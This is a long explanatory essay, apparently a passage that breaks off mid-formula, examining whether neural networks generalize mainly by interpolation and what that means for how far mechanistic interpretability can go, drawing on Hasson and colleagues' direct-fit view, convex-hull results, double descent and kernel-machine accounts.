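# If neural networks mostly interpolate, how far can mechanistic interpretability go?

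## What the question asks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers identify parts of the network and test what each part causes. Many hope for an account that a person can read and use to predict, check or correct what an AI system does.

They disagree about how much of a large network's behavior such an account could cover. One reason for doubt comes from neuroscience. In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argued that large networks and brains succeed by interpolating among many examples, without learning simple rules behind them. If that is right, there may be few simple rules for a short explanation to describe.

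### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results (often with a fixed offset) and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is the unit's activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

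A network can compute the absolute value of a number x with two hidden units, which sit between the input and the output. Unit A outputs max(0, x) and unit B outputs max(0, −x). The network adds the two, each with a weight of 1. For the input −3, the activations of A and B are 0 and 3, so the network outputs 3.

Nobody has to choose these weights by hand. Suppose the weight from unit B to the output starts at 0.5. For the training example "input −3, correct answer 3", the network outputs 1.5. A loss function turns the error into a number, here the squared difference, (1.5 − 3)² = 2.25. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes: 2 × (1.5 − 3) × 3 = −9. It is negative, so raising the weight lowers the loss. Gradient descent takes a small step in that direction. With a step size of 0.05 the weight becomes 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, the output becomes 2.85, and the loss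 falls to 0.0225. For a whole network the same update reads

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights and offsets together (the parameters), η for the step size and L for the loss.

Large language models also learn this way. They have billions or even trillions of parameters, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. Their basic training task is to predict the next word of a text, and the parameters are adjusted slightly after each attempt.

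The examples that adjust the weights are the training data. Researchers hold back other examples, the test data, to see whether the network generalizes, that is, whether it gives right answers for inputs it never met in training. If the training inputs for the small network are the eleven whole numbers from −5 to 5, then 2.5 is a fair test. Success on the training data does not guarantee success here. Three more hidden units could add the term

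max(0, x − 2) − 2·max(0, x − 2.5) + max(0, x − 3),

which is zero at every whole number and makes a spike between 2 and 3. The enlarged network still gets all eleven training examples right, and it outputs 3 for the input 2.5. Large networks have the same latitude. When a network has more parameters than training examples, according to *Neural Network Approximation* (2020), there are generally infinitely many parameter settings that fit the examples exactly. An exact fit therefore leaves open which function the network has learned. Test data, for their part, usually come from the same source as the training data, so a good test score shows in-distribution prediction and says little about an input like −1,000.

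Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in a neural network. They attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity rather than hidden information. A complete record of these values for a language model is easy to get, but it explains almost nothing about how the model works.

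### Features, circuits and how to test them

Interpretability researchers look for larger units of description. One is the feature, a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally. In the small network, unit B's activation represents how far the input lies below zero. In large models, single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features elsewhere, often as directions in the space of activations. A direction is a weighted mix of many units, which might rise when the text is about a dog, for example. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add the causal condition that turning a feature up or down should change the behavior associated with the concept.

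A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out an identifiable piece of computation. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each token. In each layer, components read from these lists and add their results back to them. Attention heads move information from one token's list to another's. MLP blocks, which are small networks much like the example above, transform the information at a single token. A circuit in a transformer might consist of a few attention heads and MLP blocks, together with the connections between them.

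To test a claim about a part, researchers interfere with it. Ablation removes or replaces the part's activity. If unit B's activation stays at zero, the small network still answers correctly for positive inputs and outputs 0 for every negative one, so the network needs B for negative inputs only. Activation patching is more specific, since it copies an activation from one run into another. Run the network on −5 and record B's activation, 5. Then run it on 2, with that 5 pasted into unit B. The output is 2 + 5 = 7. Anyone who holds that the output simply adds A and B would have predicted 7 in advance, although no ordinary input puts the network in that state. Barez and colleagues write the effect of replacing a set of components S as

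s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x) with S replaced),

where f is the model and M is some score of its output, for example how strongly it favors the right answer.

A circuit is necessary for a behavior if the behavior gets worse without it, and sufficient if the behavior persists when researchers replace the activity of everything else. Both tests can mislead. For example, Quanta Magazine describes cases of "emergent self-repair", in which other components take over the function of a part that researchers have switched off, so a weak effect does not prove that the part was not contributing.

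These tests are meant to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes matching a network's outputs from matching its internal steps. "Square the input, then take the positive square root" gives the small network's output for every possible input, but it is a false account of the network, which never squares anything. So finding a short formula that reproduces a network's answers does not show that the network uses the formula.

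### One output, one ability or a whole model

"Explaining a network" can involve quite different amounts of work. A researcher may want to know why a model gave a particular answer to one prompt. Barez and colleagues call the search for the responsible components query-level circuit discovery. The result can be exact for that prompt but useless for the next one. A researcher may instead want to explain an ability, such as comparing two numbers, by collecting many prompts that require it and looking for a circuit that accounts for performance across all of them. Averaging over prompts removes the effects of particular wordings, but it can also hide differences in how the model handles them.

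The largest aim is to explain a whole model. Simon and colleagues describe a recent split in the field between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic one, which mostly wants targeted interventions in particular cases. If interpretability can explain only a small part of what a model does, the ambitious program would fail, but the pragmatic one might be little affected. The answer also depends on how precise an explanation must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that an explanation good enough for steering a model may be far too coarse for a safety guarantee.

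### The argument for a ceiling

The case against a far-reaching mechanistic interpretability has three premises.

1. **Interpolation premise.** Neural networks generalize mostly by interpolating among their training examples.
2. **No-rules premise.** A network that generalizes in this way contains no compact rule that it uses.
3. **Brevity premise.** People can understand a network's behavior only through compact rules.
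4. **Conclusion.** Most of what a neural network does has no mechanistic explanation that people can understand.

Premises 1 and 2 come from Hasson and colleagues, though premise 2 goes a step further than they do. Their main claim is that networks do not model the rules that generated the data, but a network could lack those rules and still use some other short procedure.

Premise 3 draws on a common view of understanding as compression. Following the philosopher Wilkenfeld, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that someone understands a set of observations when they have a shorter description from which they can reproduce the observations or predict new ones. They add that brevity is not enough, because a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Premise 3 requires only that a short description be necessary for understanding, and that this description be a rule.

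The conclusion follows if "interpolate" means the same thing in premises 1 and 2, but its meaning can easily shift. Statisticians often use the word to mean fitting every training example exactly, as *Fit without fear* (2021) does. Deep networks can do this for most tasks, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). But premise 2 is false in this sense, because the two-unit network fits its eleven training examples exactly with a rule one line long.

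"Interpolate" can also mean predicting for a new input by combining the answers to similar training examples. This meaning makes premise 2 much more plausible, because a system that blends stored answers has no obvious need for an underlying rule. But a perfect score on the training data is not evidence that networks interpolate in this local sense, so premise 1 would need separate support. Premise 1 is defensible in the statisticians' sense and premise 2 in the local sense, but they can't be combined to support a conclusion because they use "interpolate" differently.

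The word "mostly" is also easy to misread. If a model interpolates in most of its everyday answers, the conclusion applies to those answers but not to a rarely used ability, which may be the one a safety researcher wants to understand.

### A ceiling in principle and a practical limit

A network's weights, together with instructions for running it, are in one sense already a complete and perfectly faithful description of it. Any conclusion about how far interpretability can go therefore has to be about compact explanations, which are much shorter than the weights or a table of the network's answers. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) score an explanation separately for faithfulness and complexity, which makes the trade-off between them explicit.

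A ceiling in principle means that no compact and faithful explanation exists. For example, if a network has stored a thousand random telephone numbers, there is almost certainly no description of its answers much shorter than the list, so no future method will find one. A practical limit means that such an explanation exists but takes too much work to find or is too long to use. For a model with a trillion parameters, an explanation a million times shorter than the weights would still have a million entries, about as many as the words in ten novels.

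Practical limits can change as methods improve. ACDC, an automatic method for finding circuits that Barez and colleagues describe, needs a separate run of the model for each connection it tests. A later method, edge attribution patching, approximates the importance of all connections from two forward passes and one backward pass. Barez and colleagues call the present shortcomings of mechanistic analysis "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". That judgment is about the state of the methods and doesn't establish that compact explanations exist.

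Interpretability could also be limited for reasons unrelated to interpolation, and refuting the three-premise argument would not remove them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider "alien concepts", which a model uses in its computation but no one can translate into human terms. A network might follow a short rule stated in such concepts and remain incomprehensible. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that this isn't a serious obstacle. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for a model's behavior, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer both as conjectures and don't argue for either. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* gives another reason for pessimism, which is that complex systems are generally hard to reduce to simple mechanisms.

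### What would count against each premise

Correct answers that no blend of similar training examples could supply would be strong evidence against the interpolation premise. One example would be the small network outputting 1,000 for −1,000 after training only on numbers between −5 and 5. This test is much harder to set up for a language model, because someone has to establish that the vast training data contained nothing similar. The premise is also only that networks mostly interpolate, so a few striking exceptions wouldn't refute it. The evidence has to cover a large share of what the model does.

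The no-rules premise would fail if researchers found a compact rule at work inside a network that interpolates, in whichever sense premise 1 establishes. Besides the rule matching the network's outputs, ablating its supposed steps should break the behavior, and patching them should change the answers as the rule predicts, on inputs not used to find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the existing evidence is mixed, with genuine algorithms in at least some models and memorized answers or collections of faulty heuristics (narrow learned rules) in others. The premise would also be in doubt if the blending procedure itself were short. For example, "find the nearest stored example and copy its answer" is a compact rule, even when the store of examples is enormous.

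The brevity premise is partly a claim about people, so the evidence has to come from people. Barez and colleagues propose a suitable measure. Some participants receive an explanation and others do not, all of them predict what the model will do on new inputs, and the usefulness of the explanation is

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

An explanation might be a set of relevant training examples, or a long map of the network that readers consult one part at a time, rather than a compact rule. If such an explanation reliably produced a large gain across a model's behavior, people would understand the network in a way that the premise rules out.

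## The direct-fit view of neural networks

The first two premises come from Hasson and colleagues, who wrote for neuroscientists. Neuroscientists usually vary one or two things at a time in a controlled experiment and look for neurons that respond. Hasson and colleagues object that simple models found this way often describe the experiment more than the brain. In their alternative, which they call direct fit, a system adjusts millions of weights to fit millions of natural examples.

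### Ideal fit, overfit and direct fit

Statistics textbooks often illustrate overfitting with noisy points around a parabola. A straight line is too simple to fit them. The curve y = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂x² is the ideal fit, because it has the same form as the rule that generated the points. A much more flexible curve can pass through every point, noise included, and swing wildly in between. Hasson and colleagues call this "explosive overfit". The usual lesson is that a model with too many parameters will not generalize.

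They add a fourth case, the direct-fit model. It is as flexible as the overfit model, but regularization (any pressure during training toward smoother or sparser solutions) stops the swings, so it predicts well for new points that lie among the old ones. The region that the training examples span is called the interpolation zone, and it contains infinitely many new inputs. A direct-fit model can do as well as the ideal fit inside this zone but fails outside it, where the parabola keeps working as long as the rule still holds.

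Hasson and colleagues describe interpolation as a local process that places a new observation among past ones by simple methods such as averaging or finding the nearest neighbor. They argue that with enough data, interpolation can replace a rule. For example, a system has to extrapolate to recognize a profile if it has seen faces only from the front, but it only has to interpolate if it has seen them from every angle.

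Hasson and colleagues' main example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network with 140 million parameters. Its developers trained it on 200 million images of 8 million people. It turns each image of 145,200 numbers into a point in a 128-dimensional space, where pictures of the same person lie close together. It reaches 95–99% accuracy on common benchmarks and also works for people outside the training set. Hasson and colleagues expect the same network to do badly on East Asian faces if it is trained only on Western ones, because its interpolation zone would be smaller.

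They set five conditions for direct fit to succeed:

1. The world has stable structure. Recognizing faces would be far harder if people swapped noses from time to time.
2. The examples cover that structure densely and widely.
3. The network has enough dimensions to represent many features at once, each spread over many units.
4. The training objective, set by the loss function, rewards useful distinctions. The same photographs could be sorted by identity or by eyelash length.
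5. Regularization prevents explosive overfit.

The direct-fit view is modeled on natural selection. Variation and selection produced wings and retinas without a theory of flight or optics, and an organism may die outside the niche that shaped its ancestors, much as a network fails outside its interpolation zone. The theory of evolution is short even though the organisms it explains are complicated, and Hasson and colleagues want a similarly short theory of neural networks.

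### The sine-wave demonstration

A network trained on 10,000 noisy samples of a sine wave, with x between −5 and 5, illustrates the view. The network had one input, three hidden layers of 300 units and one output, which gives 300 + 300² + 300² + 300 = 180,600 weights. It was then tested on 10,000 new values of x between −15 and 15. Its predictions lay on the sine curve between −5 and 5 but were poor outside that range, where a sine function with a single free parameter would still have been right.

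A second version used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. It received 100 values of a wave and had to predict the next 100. The training waves had frequencies from 2.5 to 4.5 cycles per second, except exactly 3 and 4. The network succeeded at predicting waves at 3 and 4 but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6.

In the last version, the data followed a sine wave only between −5 and 5, and a random walk, a line that drifts up and down by chance, on either side. Hasson and colleagues retrained the original network on 30,000 points from the whole range, and it accurately predicted 30,000 new ones. The sine rule would have failed over most of that range. This version best supports the argument for a ceiling, because a random walk has no short formula, so the network succeeded at a task that had no compact rule to find.

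The failure outside the training range is weaker evidence, because the architecture alone may explain it. Hasson and colleagues do not name the activation function in their text. If it was ReLU, the network's output is made of finitely many straight segments and is a straight line beyond the last bend, so it cannot follow a sine wave forever, whatever the network has learned. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proved that the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network quickly become linear outside the training range, along any direction from the origin. It also found that ReLU networks extrapolate well when the target is itself linear. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls it a "folk-theory" that deep learning is good at interpolation and poor at extrapolation, and these results show one way in which that view is too simple.

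Other architectures do better in theory. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020), networks with ReLU or tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation, fitted samples of sin(x) but did not continue the pattern outside the sampled range. The paper proposed an activation called Snake, x + sin²(*a*x), which adds a ripple to a straight line. A wide enough Snake network can approximate any well-behaved periodic function over an unbounded range. But *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) found that training often pushed the frequency *a* too high and missed the correct solution. So gradient descent can fail to find a rule the network can express, which is closer to what Hasson and colleagues had in mind.

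Accuracy inside the zone doesn't show that a network has the rule either. As Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, explain, a straight segment of width h that joins two points on a curve f misses the curve by up to

h² · max|f″| / 8,

where f″ measures how sharply f bends. For f(x) = x², segments half a unit wide leave an error of up to 0.0625. Rocha and colleagues fitted this function with networks of twelve hidden units. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly moved the bends to better places. This is fitting without the rule, just as Hasson and colleagues describe it. It is also easy to explain, since a list of twelve bends and the slopes between them is a complete and short account of the network.

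### From one input to a large model

Dense sampling is easy with a single input. Ten thousand evenly spaced points between −5 and 5 are a thousandth of a unit apart. The same spacing would take 100 million points for two inputs and 10⁴⁰ for ten. FaceNet's 128-dimensional space is much smaller than the space of images, but cutting each dimension in half still makes 2¹²⁸ regions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, with only 200 million pictures to fill them.

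Real examples therefore can't be as dense as the toy's. Interpolation can work only if faces occupy a small part of the space of possible images and the network represents them so that neighboring points should get the same answer. Hasson and colleagues accept this, and say that the difficulty of learning depends on the shape of that smaller region. The toy network doesn't have to find such a representation, because its input already lies on a line. In a large model, interpretability researchers look for features and circuits in the computation that produces this representation. The toy demonstration shows that a network can predict well without a rule, but it can't show how much of a large model's computation works that way.

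Later studies of vision support the claim that large, generic networks can learn from natural data. *Computational origins of shape perception* compared transformers of different sizes, trained on the visual experience of human adults or newborn chicks. The larger ones learned to perceive shape, but the smallest mostly did not. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* calls direct fit a viable way of learning to see. Success at these tasks does not show what computation the networks learned.

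### Rules as by-products

Hasson and colleagues regard any sine-like representation inside the sine network as an incidental by-product, present only because they put a sine wave into the training data. This is their answer to the objection that the network did learn the sine function, if only between −5 and 5. In their view, a rule that a generic network learns is a property of the data more than of the network, and the network "does not 'use' the rules to extrapolate".

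But a network can learn a rule from data and then use it to compute its outputs. The absolute-value network would have learned its rule from its eleven examples, and its two units apply that rule to every input. The comparison with evolution supports this point, since physiologists can explain how the heart's valves and chambers move blood even though selection had no plan for it. *Keep it real*, by the same three researchers, credits the progress of machine learning partly to dropping the demand that models learn human-interpretable rules, but models can still learn such rules without being required to.

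The phrase "to extrapolate" also makes the claim narrower than the no-rules premise. A network could rely on a rule throughout its interpolation zone and fail outside it because some component stops working at larger inputs, so the sine network's errors at x = 10 are weak evidence of how it gets the right answer at x = 2.

Ablation and patching can test the stronger claim, that the network doesn't use the rule at all. Suppose a researcher trains a network on sin(x) and finds a direction in its activations that tracks phase, the position within the current cycle. Ablating (removing) this direction should make the predictions much worse if the network uses it, but no worse than removing a random direction of similar size would if it is a by-product. Patching is a sharper test. The researcher runs the network on x = 0, where the output should be 0, but replaces the phase with the one from x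 = 1.57. A network that computes its answer from phase should now output about 1. Researchers have run similar tests on networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

Nastase, Zada and colleagues, including Hasson, apply the same caution to language models in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (2026). They point out that decoding a grammatical category from a model's activations doesn't show that the category drives the computation. For example, some attention heads seem to pick out direct objects, but they also respond to how semantically plausible the relation is.

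The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* describes a causal test. A language model trained only on text could predict activity in the auditory cortex of people listening to speech, but it lost this ability when researchers disrupted its information about word length. The match with the brain therefore depended on word length. Testing whether the model needs word length to predict text would require a separate ablation.

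Nastase and colleagues also consider the objection that statistical learning might produce rules. They define a rule as a compact, symbolic abstraction meant to extrapolate beyond experience, and a convention as a complex statistical regularity learned from experience. English speakers say "he drove her crazy" but not "he drove her sad", and no simple rule determines which adjectives can follow "drove her". They argue that even regular patterns, such as the plural verb in "the keys to the cabinet were missing", are conventions that a model reproduces by interpolating in a learned space.

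Much of this reply depends on how "rule" is defined. Nastase and colleagues allow that particular circuits may approximate familiar syntactic operations. For example, a circuit might find the subject, detect whether it is plural and pass the result to the verb, with some sensitivity to meaning. They could call this a convention, but a person could still describe it in two sentences. The no-rules premise has to exclude circuits like this one, but their argument does not exclude them.

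They further argue that the continuous vector arithmetic inside a language model has no symbolic counterpart. Rocha and colleagues discuss Tensor Logic as a counterexample to the general claim. In one setting, this formalism carries out exact logical deductions by multiplying and adding arrays of numbers. It shows that continuous arithmetic can implement rules, but because people designed it, it is not evidence that training produces them.

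### The glass-box reply

Hasson and colleagues call neural networks "glass boxes" because engineers specify the architecture, learning rule and objective, choose the training examples, and can read every weight. Critics often call networks black boxes, meaning that they produce the right output but nothing explains how. In Hasson and colleagues' view, this complaint assumes that understanding a network means finding human-readable rules in it. They would instead explain the network by its architecture, objective and learning rule.

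Hasson and colleagues are right about access, but a full record of a network's weights does not explain how the network works. They quote a line the physicist Richard Feynman left on a blackboard, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." But people can create a network without understanding it, because gradient descent sets the weights. Hasson and colleagues grant that a simple design does not guarantee the interpretability that people first wanted.

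Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, see no good reason to expect a short formula for a system that emerges from a long optimization process. They propose asking instead why the system has the form it has. They report that networks trained only to recognize objects predict the responses of neurons in the primate visual system as well as or better than models fitted directly to neural data. They infer that the task has few workable solutions, so its demands help explain the network's features, and they deny that such networks are mere curve-fits. This kind of explanation could help us understand why a vision network contains edge detectors, but it would help much less in predicting which photograph the network will get wrong.

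Hasson's later statements leave more room for mechanistic work. In the IIT OpenTalk interview *Brains, Machines, Models*, Hasson compares an analogue clock with a digital one. Both tell the time, so one has to study how a system works as well as what it does. Nastase and colleagues call efforts to interpret the circuits of language models valuable, but ask researchers not to read rule-based theories into them. They expect the mechanisms to look unlike a grammar, which is a much weaker claim than saying that people cannot understand them.

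### Objections and conceded limits

In TechTalks' *Artificial neural networks are more similar to the brain* (2020), Hasson and Nastase were asked about the "long tail", the rare cases that even a huge dataset misses, such as a chair seen from a strange angle or a drive through a blizzard on a flat tire. They said the problem is partly one of sampling. Collecting more data mostly adds common cases, so networks need to seek out novelty, as animals do when they move around. They added that people also handle unfamiliar situations badly, and that many fail "spectacularly" the first time they drive in snow. Their aim for a self-driving car is human-like driving in 99 percent of contexts. That may be a fair standard for a car, but a safety researcher may most need to explain what the network does in the other 1 percent.

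Another objection is that interpolation may need too much data. *Fitting Elephants* (2021) accepts interpolation as a valid strategy for big data but says that it gives no theoretical insight and may need a prohibitive number of examples. *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* argues that where a model needs a superhuman amount of data, rule learning may better explain what people do. Nastase and colleagues concede that a person would need thousands of years to read the training text of newer GPT models, but they cite experiments suggesting that models can acquire some syntax from about as much language as a child hears. Hasson's group has recorded 15 infants at home for their first two years to test whether such input is enough. This objection has less force for artificial networks, since large language models do train on a superhuman quantity of text.

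Near the end of the 2020 paper, Hasson and colleagues make their most relevant concession on the no-rules premise. They offer direct fit as an account of fast, automatic abilities such as recognizing a face (System 1), which they separate from slow, deliberate thought (System 2). People can also find general rules and apply them in unfamiliar situations. Hasson and Nastase told TechTalks that direct fit does not fully explain such abilities, and gave calculus and the laws of physics as examples. Yet they hold that deliberate thought arises from the same blindly fitted networks: "There is no other substrate from which System 2 could arise."

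If that is right, a network fitted to examples can come to use rules, since human brains have done so. Direct fit alone then doesn't imply the no-rules premise, which also requires that artificial networks have not reached that point. In 2020, Hasson and colleagues wrote that artificial networks "fail miserably" when they have to generalize across contexts. In 2026, Nastase and colleagues wrote that language models match or exceed people on tasks that include reasoning, and can draw genuine analogies between domains. They still attribute these abilities to the geometry of a learned space, not to rules.

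## Four meanings of interpolation

Whether neural networks interpolate depends on what "interpolate" means. It can refer to where a new input lies, how closely a model fits its training data, how the model computes an answer, or where the test data come from. A network can interpolate in one of these ways and not in another.

| Meaning | Definition | A case that fits | What the case lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
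| Convex-hull interpolation | The new input is a weighted average of training inputs, with non-negative weights that sum to one | A model trained only on numbers from −5 to −3 and from 3 to 5 predicts for 0 | In-distribution prediction, because the source never produces 0 |
| Zero-error interpolation | The model fits every training example exactly | The two-unit absolute-value network, trained on −5 to 5, predicts for −1,000 | Convex-hull interpolation, because −1,000 is outside the training range |
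| Local interpolation | The model combines the answers to similar training examples | A model averages the five nearest noisy examples | Zero-error interpolation, because the average differs from the individual answers |
| In-distribution prediction | The new input comes from the same source as the training data | A new measurement happens to be larger than all earlier ones | Convex-hull interpolation |

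Hasson and colleagues use more than one of these meanings. Their interpolation zone resembles a convex hull, but the averaging and nearest-neighbor search they describe are forms of local interpolation.

### Inside and outside the convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points contains all their weighted averages. For points on a line, it is the interval from the smallest to the largest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new point is outside the hull exactly when some weighted sum of its coordinates is larger than the same weighted sum for every training point. With hundreds of coordinates, there are so many possible sums that a new point nearly always exceeds every training point on at least one of them.

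Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used this fact to argue that deep networks almost never interpolate. They cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about random points spread uniformly through a ball with d dimensions. In their version, as d grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull of N training points if

N > 2^(d/2) / d,

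and almost surely falls outside if N is smaller. For 100 dimensions the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 1.1 × 10¹³. That is eleven trillion examples, and a small color photograph has thousands of dimensions.

The true number is far larger. The original theorem concerns the chance that none of the N points lies inside the hull of the others. This chance starts to fall near 2^(d/2) points, because with so many points at least one is likely to be an exception. Any particular point is still almost certain to be outside. Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018), in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, proved that the hull fills the ball only when N grows faster than exponentially, roughly as d^(d/2). Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, worked out the transition precisely. With

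N = (d / 2x)^(d/2)

points, the hull covers a share of the ball that approaches e^(−x) as d grows. Setting x = 0.69 gives a share of one half, so in 100 dimensions a new point has an even chance of falling inside only with about 10⁹³ training points. For points from a normal distribution the threshold is lower, at about e^(d/2), or 5 × 10²¹. The mistake in the 2021 paper therefore understates its own case.

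Balestriero and colleagues also tested images, which are not random points in a ball. They used three standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet (both photographs). They reduced each image to a central patch or a blurred, shrunken version, then counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share dropped exponentially as they kept more dimensions and was negligible well before they reached the full image.

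They then repeated the count on learned representations. A ResNet-18, a common vision network, turns each image into 512 numbers. With 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet test images were inside the hull of a million training images. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. A point inside the hull stays inside when coordinates are dropped, so the share for all 512 numbers can't be higher than 1%. *Over-parameterization* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) also reports that test images fall outside the training hull in a learned space of 64 dimensions.

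Such networks classify images well, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside the hull has little to do with generalizing. If the interpolation premise is about convex hulls in these spaces, it is false for image networks.

The usual reply is that natural images lie in a thin, curved region, or manifold, where a few numbers can specify each point. For example, two training points might lie on a circle at angles of 0° and 90°. A test point at 45° is halfway between them if the angle is the coordinate. In ordinary coordinates, however, the training points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the test point is about (0.71, 0.71), which is not on the straight line between them. Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this reply. In their simulations, data on a one-dimensional curve still needed exponentially many examples when the curve wound through many dimensions, and the number needed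 fell only when the data were confined to a flat subspace.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, measured hulls along the manifold instead. An autoencoder compressed the last hidden layer of small classifiers from 128 numbers to between 2 and 16. An autoencoder is a network that reduces data to a few numbers and then reconstructs the data from those numbers. Eight numbers, or even four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In these compressed spaces, almost every test image was inside the hull.

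Both results can be right, because hull membership depends on the choice of coordinates. Compressing the data can also easily place points inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which is inside the hull of the others, and applied eight popular methods for drawing data in two dimensions. In the drawings, not every corner still appeared outside the hull of the others. So counting the points inside the hull in a space of four or eight dimensions gives only weak evidence about how the original network works.

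Bonnasse-Gahot's more informative finding is that distance from the nearest training example predicted errors much better than hull membership did. The comparison was possible because, with 16 numbers, about half of the test images were outside the hull. Test images far from the training data were more likely to be misclassified even if they were inside the hull, and those just outside it were usually classified correctly.

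Local interpolation would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. Badly drawn 7s are far from most other 7s and are also hard to read, so a network that identified 7s by detecting a bar and a diagonal stroke would make more mistakes on them too.

### Fitting every example exactly

Large networks often fit noisy data exactly and still predict well, despite the textbook warning about overfitting. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, a 2018 paper, describes the relationship between model size and test error as a "double descent" curve. As a model gets larger, its test error falls, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, then falls again.

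A small linear regression shows how this can happen. The model predicts a weighted sum of the features. Suppose the first feature is always 1 and the correct answer is always twice that feature, or 2. The two training examples have noisy answers, 3 and 1. The other features are irrelevant. Each is +0.1 or −0.1, with opposite signs in the two training examples and a random sign in new inputs.

With only the first feature, the best weight is 2. The model misses both training answers by 1 but is right about new inputs. Adding one irrelevant feature allows an exact fit:

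w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 3  
w₁ − 0.1w₂ = 1

The only solution is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 10. The second weight must be large to reproduce the noise with such a small feature, and it adds or subtracts 1 on every new input.

With 100 irrelevant features, infinitely many solutions fit the training data exactly. The minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights, keeps w₁ = 2 and gives each irrelevant feature a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. Together, these small weights add 1 to the first training answer and subtract 1 from the second, matching the noise. On new inputs, their contributions of ±0.01 each mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of √100 × 0.01 = 0.1.

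| Number of weights | Errors on the two training examples | Typical error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 and 0 | 0.1 |

The peak comes at the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough weights to fit the data and only one solution fits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same explanation for the general case, and adds that double descent does not mean larger models always generalize better. In this example, the model with one weight is still the best.

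The last row also shows benign overfitting, an exact fit to noisy data that does little harm to predictions. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out when the minimum-norm solution has this property. One requirement is that the directions that hardly matter for prediction greatly outnumber the training examples, so that the noise can spread thinly across them. The example has 100 such directions and two training examples.

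In linear regression, gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm solution on its own if it starts at zero, as *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) notes. Each update adds some multiple of the training inputs to the weights, so the final weights are a linear combination of those inputs, and the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit of this kind. Generalization depends on which exact fit training selects. For example, another exact fit puts a weight of 10 on one irrelevant feature and 0 on the other 99. Its squared norm is 104, compared with 5 for the minimum-norm solution, and its error on new inputs is 1 instead of 0.1.

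*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues more generally that a flexible model can fit noise when necessary and still predict well if it has a soft inductive bias toward simple solutions, meaning a preference for them that doesn't rule out others. The paper reproduces double descent and benign overfitting with simple linear models, and concludes that neither requires a new theory of generalization. The details are less settled for deep networks. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports rigorous accounts of double descent for linear regression and a few other solvable models, but no complete theory.

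Large language models are mostly not in this regime. A model's loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. Zero loss would require a probability of 1 for every token in the training data. If the same opening words lead to "tea" in one document and "coffee" in another, the best a model can do is give each a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on that token.

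Longer passages are nearly unique, so a large enough model could memorize them over many passes through the data. But developers typically train these models for about one pass, so most passages contribute to only one update. Just before that update, the passage is new to the model, and the loss on it stays well above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A model may fit passages that recur many times almost exactly, but not the data as a whole. Zero-error interpolation therefore describes many image classifiers but not how language models generalize.

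### Networks as kernel machines

The most general argument for local interpolation comes from Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A kernel machine compares a new input x with each training example xᵢ by means of a similarity function K, the kernel, and adds up the results:

y = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b.

The coefficient aᵢ determines how much example i counts. Domingos proved that gradient descent produces a model of this form in the limit of very small steps, whatever the architecture. The kernel is

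K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(x′) dt,

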